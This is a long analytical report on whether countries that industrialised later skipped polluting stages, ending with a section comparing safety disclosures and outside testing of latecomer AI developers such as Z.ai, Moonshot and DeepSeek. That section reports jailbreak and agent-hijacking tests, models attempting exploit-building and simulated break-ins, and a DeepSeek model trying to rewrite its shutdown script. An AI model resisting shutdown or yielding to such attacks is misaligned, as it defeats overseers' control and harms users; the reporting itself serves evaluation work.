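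Emissions data have the same problem. Stern and Common (2001) estimated the turning point for sulphur emissions at $9,000 when they used only OECD members, which are mostly rich countries. With a sample covering a much wider range of incomes, they estimated it at more than $100,000. Selden and Song's data came mainly from developed countries, which may be why their turning points look so reachable.

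### Trends that only look related

Income and emissions both drift for decades, and a shock such as a new oilfield can have lasting effects. Statisticians call a series integrated if shocks to it accumulate instead of fading. Two unrelated integrated series can appear closely related because both happen to drift over the same years.

Verbeke and De Clercq (2006) tested how often the usual analysis finds an environmental Kuznets curve where none exists. They ran it on large numbers of artificial integrated series with no connection between them and found a "curve" in 40% of cases.

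The standard protection is to test for cointegration, which checks whether two drifting series keep returning to a stable relationship with each other. Few early studies did this. Perman and Stern (2003) ran the test on sulphur emissions and income in 74 countries from 1960 to 1990. They found cointegration in about half of the countries, but in many of those, pollution fell and then rose as income grew, the opposite of the predicted pattern.

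Martin Wagner (2008) showed that even these tests were unsuitable. The equation contains the square of income, and the square of a drifting series doesn't behave like an ordinary drifting series. The tests also treat countries as independent, although booms, recessions and oil prices affect many of them together. When Wagner used methods that deal with both problems, the hump disappeared. His study and two others that separated the effect of income from the effect of time more carefully found that sulphur and carbon dioxide emissions simply rise with income.

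Stern argues that sulphur emissions have fallen in so many rich countries because of a decline over time that is separate from the effect of income. He compares each country's growth in emissions with its growth in income over several decades, starting in 1971. A 1% rise in income raises emissions from industry by about 0.85% to 0.9%. But in a typical country with no income growth, sulphur and greenhouse gas emissions fall by 1% to 1.5% a year.

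Suppose the income elasticity is 0.9 and the yearly decline is 1.5%.

| Growth in income per head | Effect of growth | Effect of time | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | +5.4% | −1.5% | +3.9% |
| 2% a year | +1.8% | −1.5% | +0.3% |
| 1% a year | +0.9% | −1.5% | −0.6% |

Middle-income countries often grow fast, so their emissions rise, while rich countries usually grow slowly, so theirs level off or fall. A graph of emissions against income can therefore show a hump even though getting richer never reduces emissions in this calculation.

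"Time" here stands for whatever changed over those years, including new technology and new laws. Some of those changes may have happened because rich countries could afford them, so income may still have played an indirect role. But Stern's result does mean that countries at many income levels got cleaner for reasons other than their own growth.

### A curve with no change of taste

The economists William Brock and Scott Taylor need even less to produce a hump. *The Green Solow Model* adds pollution to Robert Solow's standard account of growth, in which poor countries grow quickly while they add machines and buildings, then slow down as each extra machine adds less to output. Brock and Taylor assume that a country always spends the same share of its output on reducing pollution, and that the technology for reducing it keeps improving.

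Emissions grow at the rate of economic growth minus the rate at which emissions per dollar of output fall. Suppose emissions per dollar fall by a steady 3% a year. When the economy grows at 7%, emissions rise by about 4% a year. They peak when growth slows to 3%, and once it has slowed to 2%, they fall by about 1% a year. This rise and fall happens without any change in government policy or in how much people care about clean air.

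In this model, spending on pollution control rises exactly in proportion to income, so pollution can rise and then fall as a country gets richer even if the country doesn't treat a clean environment as a luxury. A planner can also treat safety as a luxury, spending a growing share of income on it, while risk keeps rising. A rise and fall in pollution is therefore weak evidence that people treat a clean environment as a luxury.

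American history gives Brock and Taylor some support. Emissions per dollar were falling about 25 years before total emissions peaked for sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds, and about 50 years before the peak for nitrogen oxides. If the clean-up had started when Americans became rich enough to want it, the fall should have begun at about the time total emissions peaked.

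The model also predicts that countries' emissions per head will move closer together, and Brock and Taylor found that they did across 165 countries between 1960 and 1998. Depending on the version, their equation accounts for 14% to 42% of the differences in how fast countries' carbon dioxide emissions grew.

Stern objects that Brock and Taylor don't explain why the share spent on pollution control should be constant. In their model, pollution also peaks because growth slows as a country gets richer, yet a country's starting income is a poor predictor of how fast it will grow. Stefanski (2013) adds that the fall in emissions per dollar has sped up by more than economic growth has slowed. If so, most of the improvement came from faster cleaning, and the model takes the speed of cleaning as given.

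### Did rich countries export their pollution?

Rich countries may also have become cleaner by importing dirty goods instead of making them. A country whose weak rules attract polluting industry is called a pollution haven. If havens explained the curve, total pollution would not have fallen, and the last countries to industrialise would have nowhere to send their dirty factories.

Trade theory makes this plausible. Developing countries have plenty of labour and natural resources, so free trade encourages them to specialise in goods that need both, many of which are dirty to produce. Strict rules in rich countries give polluting firms another reason to move to developing ones.

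The measured effect of offshoring is small. Arik Levinson, one of the three economists who re-examined the monitoring data, studied American factories in *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing* (2009). Over about 30 years, their pollution fell by about 60% while their output rose by 70%. Most of the improvement came from cleaner technology, and the rest came from a change in the mix of goods they produced. Imports could explain no more than about half of that change, so offshoring accounts for at most about a quarter of the clean-up. Stern, reviewing this and similar research, finds "a weak role if any" for offshoring in developed countries. He mentions a possible exception inside the United States, where richer states may have cut carbon emissions by buying electricity from other states.

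Rich countries import many goods whose production caused heavy emissions elsewhere, but that doesn't show that production moved abroad. Poorer countries often use dirtier methods to make the same product, so even balanced trade in identical goods would make the rich country a net importer of emissions.

### Which pollutants fit

Surveys of this research can make the curve look better established than it is. *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent surveys cover about 200 articles, about 80% of which support the curve. But about 40% of the articles look at a single country, and another 40% look at fewer than ten countries or at a group of similar ones. Counting articles also gives careful studies the same weight as studies whose methods would have found a curve even in random data.

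The meta-analysis *Economic growth and environmental quality* pooled 588 estimates and examined why they differed. The data, the statistical method and the choice of pollutant all affected whether estimates showed pollution rising and then falling with income, and where the turning point was. For greenhouse gases, the evidence did not support this pattern.

| Type of damage | As income rises | Fit with the curve |
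|---|---|---|
| Smoke and fine particles in the air | often rise, then fall | best, but the turning point is uncertain |
| Sulphur dioxide in city air | depends on the data and equation | unclear |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions | peak in samples of rich countries, keep rising in wider ones | poor |
| Unsafe water and poor sanitation | fall from the start | poor, because there is no rising stage |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | rise in most careful studies | disputed |
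| Municipal waste | rises | poor |
| Deforestation | shows no clear relation | poor |

Even in the best case, which is the study of fine particles that Stern reports, concentrations peak near the world's average income, and further growth in rich countries reduces them only slightly.

Recent studies disagree most about carbon dioxide. Using 191 countries from 1989 to 2022, Bettarelli and colleagues find that emissions per head peak at an income of about $25,000. *Beyond the inverted U-shape* (2026) uses 69 countries from 1971 to 2014 and finds no such peak, either across all the countries or within the rich, middle-income or poor groups. It argues that the usual equation, which allows only one hump, is heavily biased towards finding an inverted U. When a cubic term is added, emissions across all the countries tend to rise, fall and rise again as income grows. Bettarelli and colleagues also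 tried a cubic term, but it made no significant difference in their data.

The data up to 2022 include more years of climate policy, which could explain some of the disagreement. Bettarelli and colleagues' basic equation leaves policy out, so if rich countries cut emissions because of a carbon tax, the cut appears as an effect of income. The equation also counts only emissions from each country's own territory. I would therefore not read $25,000 as the income at which emissions start to fall by themselves.

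Smoke soon harms people nearby, and they can see where it comes from. A government that cleans it up gives most of the benefit to its own citizens, who may vote for it in return. Stern noted in 2003 that economic theory predicts governments will deal with such local damage before global damage. A country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, including people not yet born. Cutting these emissions is also technically harder, because a filter that removes soot from a chimney's smoke lets carbon dioxide through.

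A fall in one pollutant can also hide a rise in another. Stern describes how the mix of air pollution in developed countries shifted from particles to sulphur and nitrogen oxides, and then to carbon dioxide. Each of the older pollutants could rise and then fall with income while the total damage stayed high.

Species loss fits the rise-and-fall pattern badly because a country can slow its losses as it gets richer but can't bring back extinct species. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues argued in 1995 that advice to grow first and clean up later assumes the damage done during growth is reversible and not bad enough to stop growth itself. If either assumption is wrong, rushing through the polluting stage can leave a country worse off.

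### What brought pollution down

Policy explains much of what income doesn't. Bettarelli and colleagues measured how strict each country's climate policy was by its average carbon price, counting only the emissions subject to that price. Countries with stricter policies emitted less at a given income, and their emissions changed less as income grew. Carbon taxes had the largest effect. Rich countries may adopt such taxes more readily, so the comparison can't fully separate policy from wealth, but two equally rich countries can have very different emissions.

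Panayotou (1997) had found something similar in 30 countries between 1982 and 1994. Growth did less environmental damage in countries with better institutions, as measured by indicators such as the rule of law and the efficiency of the bureaucracy.

Democracy reduces pollution less reliably than the luxury-good story suggests. In that story, richer voters want cleaner air and political freedom lets them get it. Harbaugh and colleagues found less sulphur dioxide in more democratic countries, but Joshi and Beck (2018) found that political freedom made the environmental effect of growth worse, possibly because it also gives polluting industries more room to lobby against regulation.

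Lead in petrol shows that clean-up can depend only loosely on income. By the early 1990s most developed countries had substantially cut the lead in their petrol, and so had many poorer ones. Nearly all rich countries had low levels, while levels in poor countries varied widely. Stern finds that developing countries often adopt cleaner technology only a short time after rich ones, so pollution in countries that industrialise later may also start to fall at an earlier stage of development.

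The evidence suggests that some pollutants, mainly those in city air, rise and then fall with income, and that much of the fall is due to policy. It doesn't justify expecting every kind of harm to decline in every country once income passes a certain level.

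## Did countries that industrialised later skip the dirty stage?

Most countries that industrialised later did not skip the dirty stage. But they often adopted pollution rules and clean equipment at lower incomes than the first industrialisers had, and some cleaned up faster. Whether that counts as leapfrogging depends on how the term is defined.

A country can leapfrog in equipment, by installing clean machines at a lower income than the pioneers did, or in rules, by passing strict laws at an earlier stage of development. It can also leapfrog in outcomes, by using less energy or polluting less than the pioneers did at the same income. Clean equipment and strict rules don't guarantee clean outcomes. Suppose a latecomer's cars each emit 80% less than the pioneers' cars did at the same income, but cars have become so cheap that people own six times as many. Total pollution from cars is then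 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 times what the pioneers produced.

### Rules at lower incomes

The best evidence on rules concerns coal-fired power stations. Lovely and Popp (2011), in *Trade, technology, and the environment*, asked whether inventions in the countries that first regulated these plants' emissions affected when other countries followed. They collected the dates when countries limited sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from the plants, and used patents to measure how good the available control technology was at each date.

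Countries that adopted pollution rules later did so at progressively lower incomes. Lovely and Popp found that openness to trade, which makes foreign technology easier to get, led countries to regulate earlier. They also found that countries that protected domestic industries from imports tended to regulate earlier, because sheltered producers can pass the cost of the equipment on to their customers.

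This pattern is compatible with clean air being a luxury good. Suppose a household with an income of $10,000 would pay $100 a year for cleaner air, and that the amount it would pay has an income elasticity of 1.5. If cleaner air costs $100 per household, a government that follows its citizens' wishes acts when their income reaches $10,000. If the cost falls to p dollars, it acts at an income of

Y* = 10,000 × (p/100)^(1/1.5)

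| Yearly cost per household | Income at which the country acts |
|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 |
| $50 | $6,300 |
| $25 | $4,000 |
| $12.50 | $2,500 |

Households in this example still spend a larger share of their income on clean air as they get richer. Yet if the equipment's price has fallen to an eighth of the original, a latecomer buys it at a quarter of the income at which the pioneer did. The more strongly people treat clean air as a luxury, the less a lower price helps. With an elasticity of 3, halving the cost lowers the income threshold only to about $7,900.

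Limits on car exhaust spread in a similar way. Before 2000, China had no emission standards for cars, and many drivers used leaded petrol. In 2000 the government banned leaded petrol, required catalytic converters to clean exhaust gases, and adopted Euro I, the European limits of 1992. It scheduled Euro II for 2004, ten years after Europe had introduced it.

In calendar years, China's emission limits were therefore eight to ten years behind Europe's, and Europe kept tightening its own. In 2000, a new car in China could emit 0.49 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, while Europe's limit was 0.15. In 2005 the limits were 0.25 and 0.08, so China still allowed about three times as much.

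China adopted catalytic converters at an earlier stage of development than the United States did. In 2002 it had about as many cars per person as the United States had in 1913, and American carmakers did not fit converters widely until the 1975 models. Converters were not available in 1913, so the comparison is better evidence of the technology China inherited than of how much its government cared about pollution. But it does show that a country can trail the leaders' current practice and still do far more than they did at the same stage.

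The lag can also shrink. In April 2020 India moved straight from its version of Euro IV to its version of Euro VI, about six years after Europe began to apply Euro VI.

### The long end of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a less encouraging case. Clinical studies began to show in 1969 that it harmed people, and many countries started to phase it out in the 1970s. According to Our World in Data, Japan was the first country to ban it completely, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in 2021.

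The countries in between were slow to start. Atieno writes in ScienceAfrica that almost all low- and middle-income countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002. Drivers in 117 countries were using it less than 20 years before Algeria's last stocks ran out, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). Many poorer countries had already cut the amount of lead in each litre by the early 1990s, but a country can do that and still sell leaded petrol for years.

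Countries that began their phase-out later took less time to finish it, mainly because they made at least one very large cut within two years, while the pioneers had made gradual cuts. They had probably learned from the pioneers which steps they could skip.

Hilton and Levinson (1998), in *Factoring the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, studied 48 countries over 20 years and split each country's lead pollution from cars into the lead in a litre of petrol and the number of litres that drivers burned. Richer people burn more petrol, so growth on its own pushes lead pollution up. The rules mattered so much in this case because pollution fell where governments cut the lead content, which they can do at almost any income.

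Catalytic converters also helped spread unleaded petrol. Lead ruins converters, so a country that imported cars fitted with them needed unleaded petrol. But as rich countries close their markets to a harmful product, its makers depend more on the countries that have not yet banned it, so the suppliers of lead additives had a reason to slow the change. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq, in part to keep selling its additive there.

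### Rules that nobody enforced

Adopting cleaner technology early does little good if nobody checks that it is used. In 1999 the Chinese government aimed to have 10% of taxis and 20% of buses in 12 cities running on cleaner fuels by 2001. By May 2002 China had about 129,000 vehicles that could use such fuels, but nobody was monitoring how many did.

Shanghai went furthest, because the city subsidised liquefied petroleum gas. Garages converted about 90% of its 42,600 taxis to run on the fuel. Although Shanghai had clean equipment, a target and money, most of the converted taxis failed even Euro I, a limit that ordinary new cars had to meet. A city official later acknowledged this and said the cause was the conversion, which had raised the taxis' nitrogen oxide emissions by 30%.

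Where officials do measure pollution, they may have reasons to understate it. China began replacing manual air-quality readings with automatic ones as part of a campaign against pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and just after each city switched. Reported concentrations of coarse particles rose by 35%. Local officials had probably been under-reporting pollution, since the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier.

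Lists of adoption dates make latecomers look better than they are, because a country that copies a European law word for word may lack the inspectors and laboratories to enforce it. The pioneers had enforcement problems too, so a comparison of countries at the same stage of development should use real emissions for both groups.

### Did clean equipment arrive with foreign investment?

When a foreign company builds a factory in a poorer country, it can bring its newest technology. In *Limits to Leapfrogging in Energy Technologies*, Gallagher (2006) examined whether this happened in the three main joint ventures between American and Chinese carmakers: Beijing Jeep, Shanghai GM and Chang'An Ford. Gallagher also interviewed 90 officials, industry representatives and experts in the two countries. Before the late 1990s, the American companies did little to help China skip to cleaner or more energy-efficient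 technology.

Beijing Jeep shows why. Its American partner made its money by selling kits of parts for the Jeep Cherokee, which Chinese workers assembled, so it had little reason to teach them how to design a car. Beijing Jeep began producing the Cherokee in 1985 and never updated it. It also kept making an older jeep, based on a Soviet design from the 1950s, which consistently outsold the Cherokee. After nearly 20 years, the company would say only that all its vehicles met the Euro I emission standard and that some could meet Euro II.

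Shanghai GM did better. The Chinese government had long wanted foreign carmakers to set up technical centres with their partners, and General Motors was the first to agree. The centre employed about 400 Chinese engineers and had its own emissions laboratory. All of Shanghai GM's models met Euro II before China required it nationally. Chinese buyers also cared about fuel costs, and the company's Buick saloon had a reputation for using too much fuel, so Shanghai GM gave it a smaller engine. The Chinese version then used less fuel than the American one.

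None of the three carmakers brought China pollution controls as good as those on new cars in Japan, the United States or Europe. There was no sign that they had gone there to escape strict rules at home. They complied easily whenever China tightened its limits, but had little reason to do better than the law required. Advanced catalytic converters cost more, and China's poor-quality fuel stopped them from working properly. China also exported only a handful of cars, so its factories faced little pressure to meet foreign limits.

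Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner had more trouble meeting the rules because they lacked the technology. Gallagher concluded that leapfrogging would take both stricter Chinese policies and more capable Chinese firms.

China's wind power industry developed differently from its car industry over the same period. At a meeting held by the Wilson Center (2006), a research institute in Washington, the climate policy researcher Joanna Lewis described growing transfers of technology to Chinese makers of wind turbines, while Gallagher described how little was reaching the car industry. China's national income was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

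Dialogue Earth gives most of the credit for wind power in China and India to domestic firms, with support from national policies. By 2006, the Indian company Suzlon had 52% of its home market and 8% of world turbine sales, and Goldwind had become the leading Chinese manufacturer. These firms owned their factories and decided what to improve, whereas the engineers at Beijing Jeep depended on a partner that profited from selling them kits.

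### Solar panels in Pakistan and electric cars in Ethiopia

More recently, Pakistan has shown how fast clean equipment can spread when its price falls. It imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, roughly twice as much as the year before, according to the energy research group Ember. Solar supplied about a quarter of Pakistan's grid electricity in the first four months of 2025. Many more panels are on the roofs of homes and factories, and grid statistics miss much of their output.

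Pakistan is a poor country, and no law forced these buyers to go solar. Grid electricity had become expensive and unreliable, while Chinese panels had become very cheap. Most buyers wanted lower bills, and cleaner air was a side effect. But Pakistan had already built coal and gas power stations, so it has added a clean source of power without skipping the dirty ones. As solar users buy less from the grid, other customers have to cover more of its fixed costs.

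In January 2024 Ethiopia became the first country to ban imports of petrol and diesel cars. Its government wanted to spend less foreign currency on fuel, and nearly all of the country's electricity comes from cheap hydropower. By 2025 officials counted roughly 100,000 electric vehicles on the roads, many of them from China. Few Ethiopians own a car, so most of the country's future drivers could start with an electric one. Drivers complain, however, that chargers, spare parts and trained mechanics are scarce, especially outside the capital, and the shift to electric cars may not last if people can't keep them running.

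Both countries are skipping older generations of equipment. It is too early to tell whether they will pollute less than richer countries did at the same income.

### Do latecomers use less energy?

In *Energy Leapfrogging*, van Benthem compared energy use in developing countries with energy use in today's rich countries when they were equally poor. He used data on energy use, energy prices and income in 76 countries and eight sectors of the economy from 1960 to 2006. If better technology lets latecomers grow on less energy, they should use less than rich countries did at the same income, or their energy use should rise less as their income grows.

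He found neither. The two groups used about the same amount of energy per person at the same income. The table gives the income elasticity of energy use for incomes between $3,500 and $10,000 per person, the range in which he could compare the two groups.

| How the estimate handles changes over time | Developing countries | Rich countries in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Same yearly effects for every country | 0.67 | 0.24 |
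| Separate yearly effects for each group | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| No adjustment | 0.73 | 0.63 |

By the top row's estimates, 10% more income brings 6.7% more energy use in a developing country, compared with 2.4% in a rich country when it was at the same stage, which is the opposite of leapfrogging. The elasticity was higher for developing countries in all five versions he tried, but the estimates for rich countries are imprecise, and even the largest gap could be due to chance. The safest reading is that latecomers' energy use grew with income about as fast as the pioneers' had, or perhaps faster.

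Van Benthem accepts that developing countries adopted more efficient machines but concludes that other trends cancelled out the savings. He finds some evidence that people now buy goods and services that use more energy than those bought by people at the same income in the past. If a modern refrigerator uses half as much electricity as an old one but twice as many families can afford one, total use stays the same. Rich countries have also moved some of their heavy industry to poorer ones, but his results for individual sectors suggest that this can't fully explain the missing savings.

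Other data fit van Benthem's result. Between 1971 and 2005, as the average developing country caught up in income, its use per person of most energy sources also moved towards the world average. But both datasets end before solar panels and electric cars became cheap.

### Do latecomers pollute less?

Pollution can fall even when energy use doesn't, because a power station can burn the same coal and filter the smoke. *Confronting the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Dasgupta, Laplante and colleagues, 2002) compares several views of how pollution changes with income. On the most pessimistic view, countries compete for investment by keeping their environmental rules weak, so pollution stays high everywhere. Dasgupta and colleagues note that people who believe in this "race to the bottom" want to restrict trade and investment to remove the cost advantage of countries with weak rules. On another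 view, industrial societies keep inventing new pollutants as they bring the old ones under control.

Dasgupta and colleagues were more hopeful. They argued that the curve was becoming flatter and moving to the left, so that pollution in developing countries would peak at a lower level and a lower income than it had in rich ones. They credited freer markets, the spread of clean technology and new kinds of regulation, such as an Indonesian scheme that graded factories by colour and published the grades. Stern (2004), who doubts the original curve, cites their article as evidence that developing countries are dealing with their pollution. But they drew on other studies and did not estimate the new curve themselves, so their article is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

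China is a large, more recent test case. Its air was among the dirtiest in the world in 2013, when the government set targets for cutting fine particles in the main urban regions. It restricted coal burning, closed or refitted factories and limited the number of cars in some cities. By 2022 average concentrations of fine particles had fallen by about 40%, according to University of Chicago estimates. These estimates rely on satellites, so local officials could not have produced the fall by adjusting their monitors.

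China began its clean-up in 2013, when its income per head was still much lower than that of the United States in 1970, the year Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act. It then moved fast. This shortened the dirty stage, but hundreds of millions of people had already breathed very dirty air for decades, and many of them suffered permanent harm.

### When latecomers leapfrogged

These cases suggest four conditions that make early adoption more likely, and these conditions can apply to AI safeguards as well as to scrubbers and solar panels.

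1. **The clean option is cheap, or better for the buyer.** Pakistanis bought solar panels to cut their bills, and Chinese drivers wanted a Buick that used less fuel.
2. **It comes built into something latecomers want anyway.** A buyer who imports a modern car gets its catalytic converter too. A partner that supplies an old model passes on old controls.
3. **A law or an export market requires it, and someone checks.** Foreign carmakers in China met each new limit but seldom went beyond it. Shanghai's taxis show what can happen when checks are weak.
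4. **Local firms can operate, repair and improve it.** Chinese and Indian turbine makers could do this, while Chinese carmakers without foreign partners struggled to meet the limits.

The evidence for the export-market condition is the thinnest. China's carmakers fit it, since they sold almost entirely at home and faced little foreign pressure, but one industry is a weak test.

Latecomers don't always need all four. Solar panels spread in Pakistan without a mandate because they paid for themselves. Catalytic converters need a law because most of the benefit goes to other people in the street, and almost none to the driver who pays. Adoption depends more on the requirement and the checks when more of the harm falls on outsiders.

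The conditions predict whether latecomers adopt a clean technology or rule early, but not how much total harm results. Harm can still grow if people use much more of the product, as van Benthem's results suggest happened with energy.

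## What do latecomer developers do about safety, and is it changing?

Most latecomer AI developers publish little about safety, and outside testers have found that some of their models help with dangerous requests more readily than the leaders' models. In late 2026, several latecomers tightened their rules for releasing models. DeepSeek's new policy, the most detailed, came more than three years after Anthropic's first.

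### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis counted how often nine Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) publish safety results for their models. The developers released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. This table uses totals from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the count.

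| What the developer published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some other safety disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing about safety | 813 | 94.9% |

Most of the published results came out after launch. For an open-weight model, this is too late to affect the most important decision, which is whether to release the weights, because the developer can't take them back.

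The developers may have run many tests that they kept private. The count also treats every release alike, so a developer that publishes a thorough report on its best model and then releases 19 smaller versions without reports scores 5%. The count goes back to 2021, when language models could do much less harm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would presumably also fall short of 100% if someone counted their early models and minor versions. So the 3.6% shows that Chinese developers disclose very little, but not how far they are behind the leaders.

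The low total is also hard to explain with a simple wealth effect. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large, rich companies, yet a total this low makes it unlikely that any of them routinely publishes results.

CAISI noted that Z.ai, for example, had published coding scores for its GLM-5.2 model but no results for cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking or refusal of harmful requests. Z.ai evidently had the staff and computers to test the model, but it chose to publish the scores that help sell it.

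### What outside testers found

CAISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards in mid-2026. Some used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Others tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
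| 10 tasks that involve building an exploit | refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but many more than US models did |
| Hijacking with 31 published attacks | never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |

GLM-5.2 seems to refuse cyber requests mainly when they sound malicious. That is a weak defence, because a criminal can ask for an exploit in the same neutral words that a company would use when testing its own software.

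The model did best against hijacking, which mostly harms the customer using it. It did much worse on biology questions, where a dangerous answer would mostly harm strangers. We'd expect this pattern from a developer that first adds the safeguards its customers want. But this is only one model, and the biology test measured how often and in how much detail it answered, not whether the answers were correct.

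CAISI's set-up also widened the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models. CAISI tested the public versions of the American models, including the filters their developers run on their servers. But it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. This is a fair way to compare how much harm people could do with the models, since anyone can run GLM-5.2 the same way, but it is a less fair measure of Z.ai's effort on safety.

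The misuse results are a best case for GLM-5.2's safety, because CAISI tried to get past the model's refusals only with prompts and did not edit its weights.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026 with the weights planned for release by 27 July, had the same weakness as GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 was also better at these tasks than GLM-5.2. In AISI's 32-step simulated break-in, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best open-weight model had therefore become more dangerous within a month without becoming noticeably better protected against this kind of use.

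UK AISI and CAISI wanted to measure ability, so they switched off the American models' server-side filters for these tests. Their results therefore don't show how much more an American model would have refused.

A test of DeepSeek gives a better idea of how much protection a model loses when its weights are public. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, checked whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The developer, its wealth and its country were the same both times. The guardrails prevented about 70% of the attempts, and people who download the weights don't get them.

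### Latecomers outside China

American and European latecomers don't have consistently better records. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. The panel looked at risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

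MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports the scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The rankings come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), except those of Z.ai and Alibaba, which follow from the other companies' rankings.

| Developer | Country | Place | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 1 | C+ (2.66) |
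| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | United States | 2–3 | C |
| Meta | United States | 4 | above xAI |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | China | 5–6 | above xAI |
| xAI | United States | 7 | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | 8 | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | 9 | F (0.33) |

The three frontier developers took the top three places, so the latecomers do less, which fits the luxury-good idea. But wealth doesn't explain the order among the latecomers. Z.ai, which earns little, placed above xAI, which now belongs to the much richer SpaceX. Nationality doesn't explain the order either, since two Chinese developers placed above an American one and a French one.

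In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the three leaders were already well ahead of the other five companies it covered. On safety frameworks (written plans for handling severe risks), each leader got a C+ and the others got between a D+ and an F. On existential safety, each leader got a D and the others all got an F. The gap was smaller on information sharing, where one latecomer got a C, the same as the lowest grade among the leaders.

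Meta and xAI are both rich American companies, but between the winter and summer indexes Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These moves don't look like the steady improvement we would expect if safety simply followed wealth. They may mean little, though, because the latecomers' scores were close enough that small differences could change their order.

The grades rest on public data and on what companies tell the Future of Life Institute, so a developer that tests carefully but discloses nothing will get a poor grade. The institute says it publishes the index to counter competitive pressures that may reward profit over safety. That gives it a reason to grade harshly, but not an obvious reason to favour Z.ai over xAI.

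Amazon, which would make a useful comparison with Z.ai, isn't one of the nine companies.

### DeepSeek's new policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

DeepSeek sells access to its models and publishes their weights, and the policy requires separate approval for each. A model can therefore be approved for DeepSeek's website but not for download. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four risk areas without the filters it runs on its own servers.

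The policy then compares the model with two others in each risk area: the best open-weight model and the best closed model available through a developer's service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek sorts models separately for each risk rather than by an overall ranking. A model that is mediocre at most things could therefore face strict rules if it is unusually good at cyberattacks.

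| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open-weight model | the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the best closed one | analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | at least equal to the best closed model | as for L2, plus written evidence of a safety margin below the red lines |

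DeepSeek's policy includes a list of red lines, which are dangers the company considers unacceptable. It took the list partly from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed model scores 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 55 is in L1, one that scores 70 is in L2, and one that scores 92 is in L3. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model that scored 70 drops from L2 to L1, though it is as dangerous as before.

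This design is defensible, because if criminals can already download a model that scores 75, DeepSeek gives them little extra help by publishing one that scores 70. But each company that publishes a slightly stronger model relaxes the rules for all the others, and if they all reason like this, open-weight models could become very dangerous in small steps. The red lines are supposed to prevent that, but DeepSeek's full red-line analysis begins only at L2, and ChinaTechNews reports that the policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

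The strictest tier, L3, may also apply rarely, because DeepSeek's models are some months behind the best closed ones. That would change if DeepSeek caught up or specialised in a dangerous skill. L2 matters more at present, because if DeepSeek has the best open-weight model in a risk area and releases a better one, the new model is automatically in L2 or L3.

So DeepSeek has promised to do more about safety as it catches up, which is one thing the luxury-good idea predicts. But the tiers depend on how capable the model is, not on DeepSeek's income. A poor developer with a very capable model would have to meet the same conditions as a rich one.

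The policy distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but may not be inclined to. DeepSeek says it will test for both abilities and tendencies, and will also test how well its safeguards work. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can delay the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

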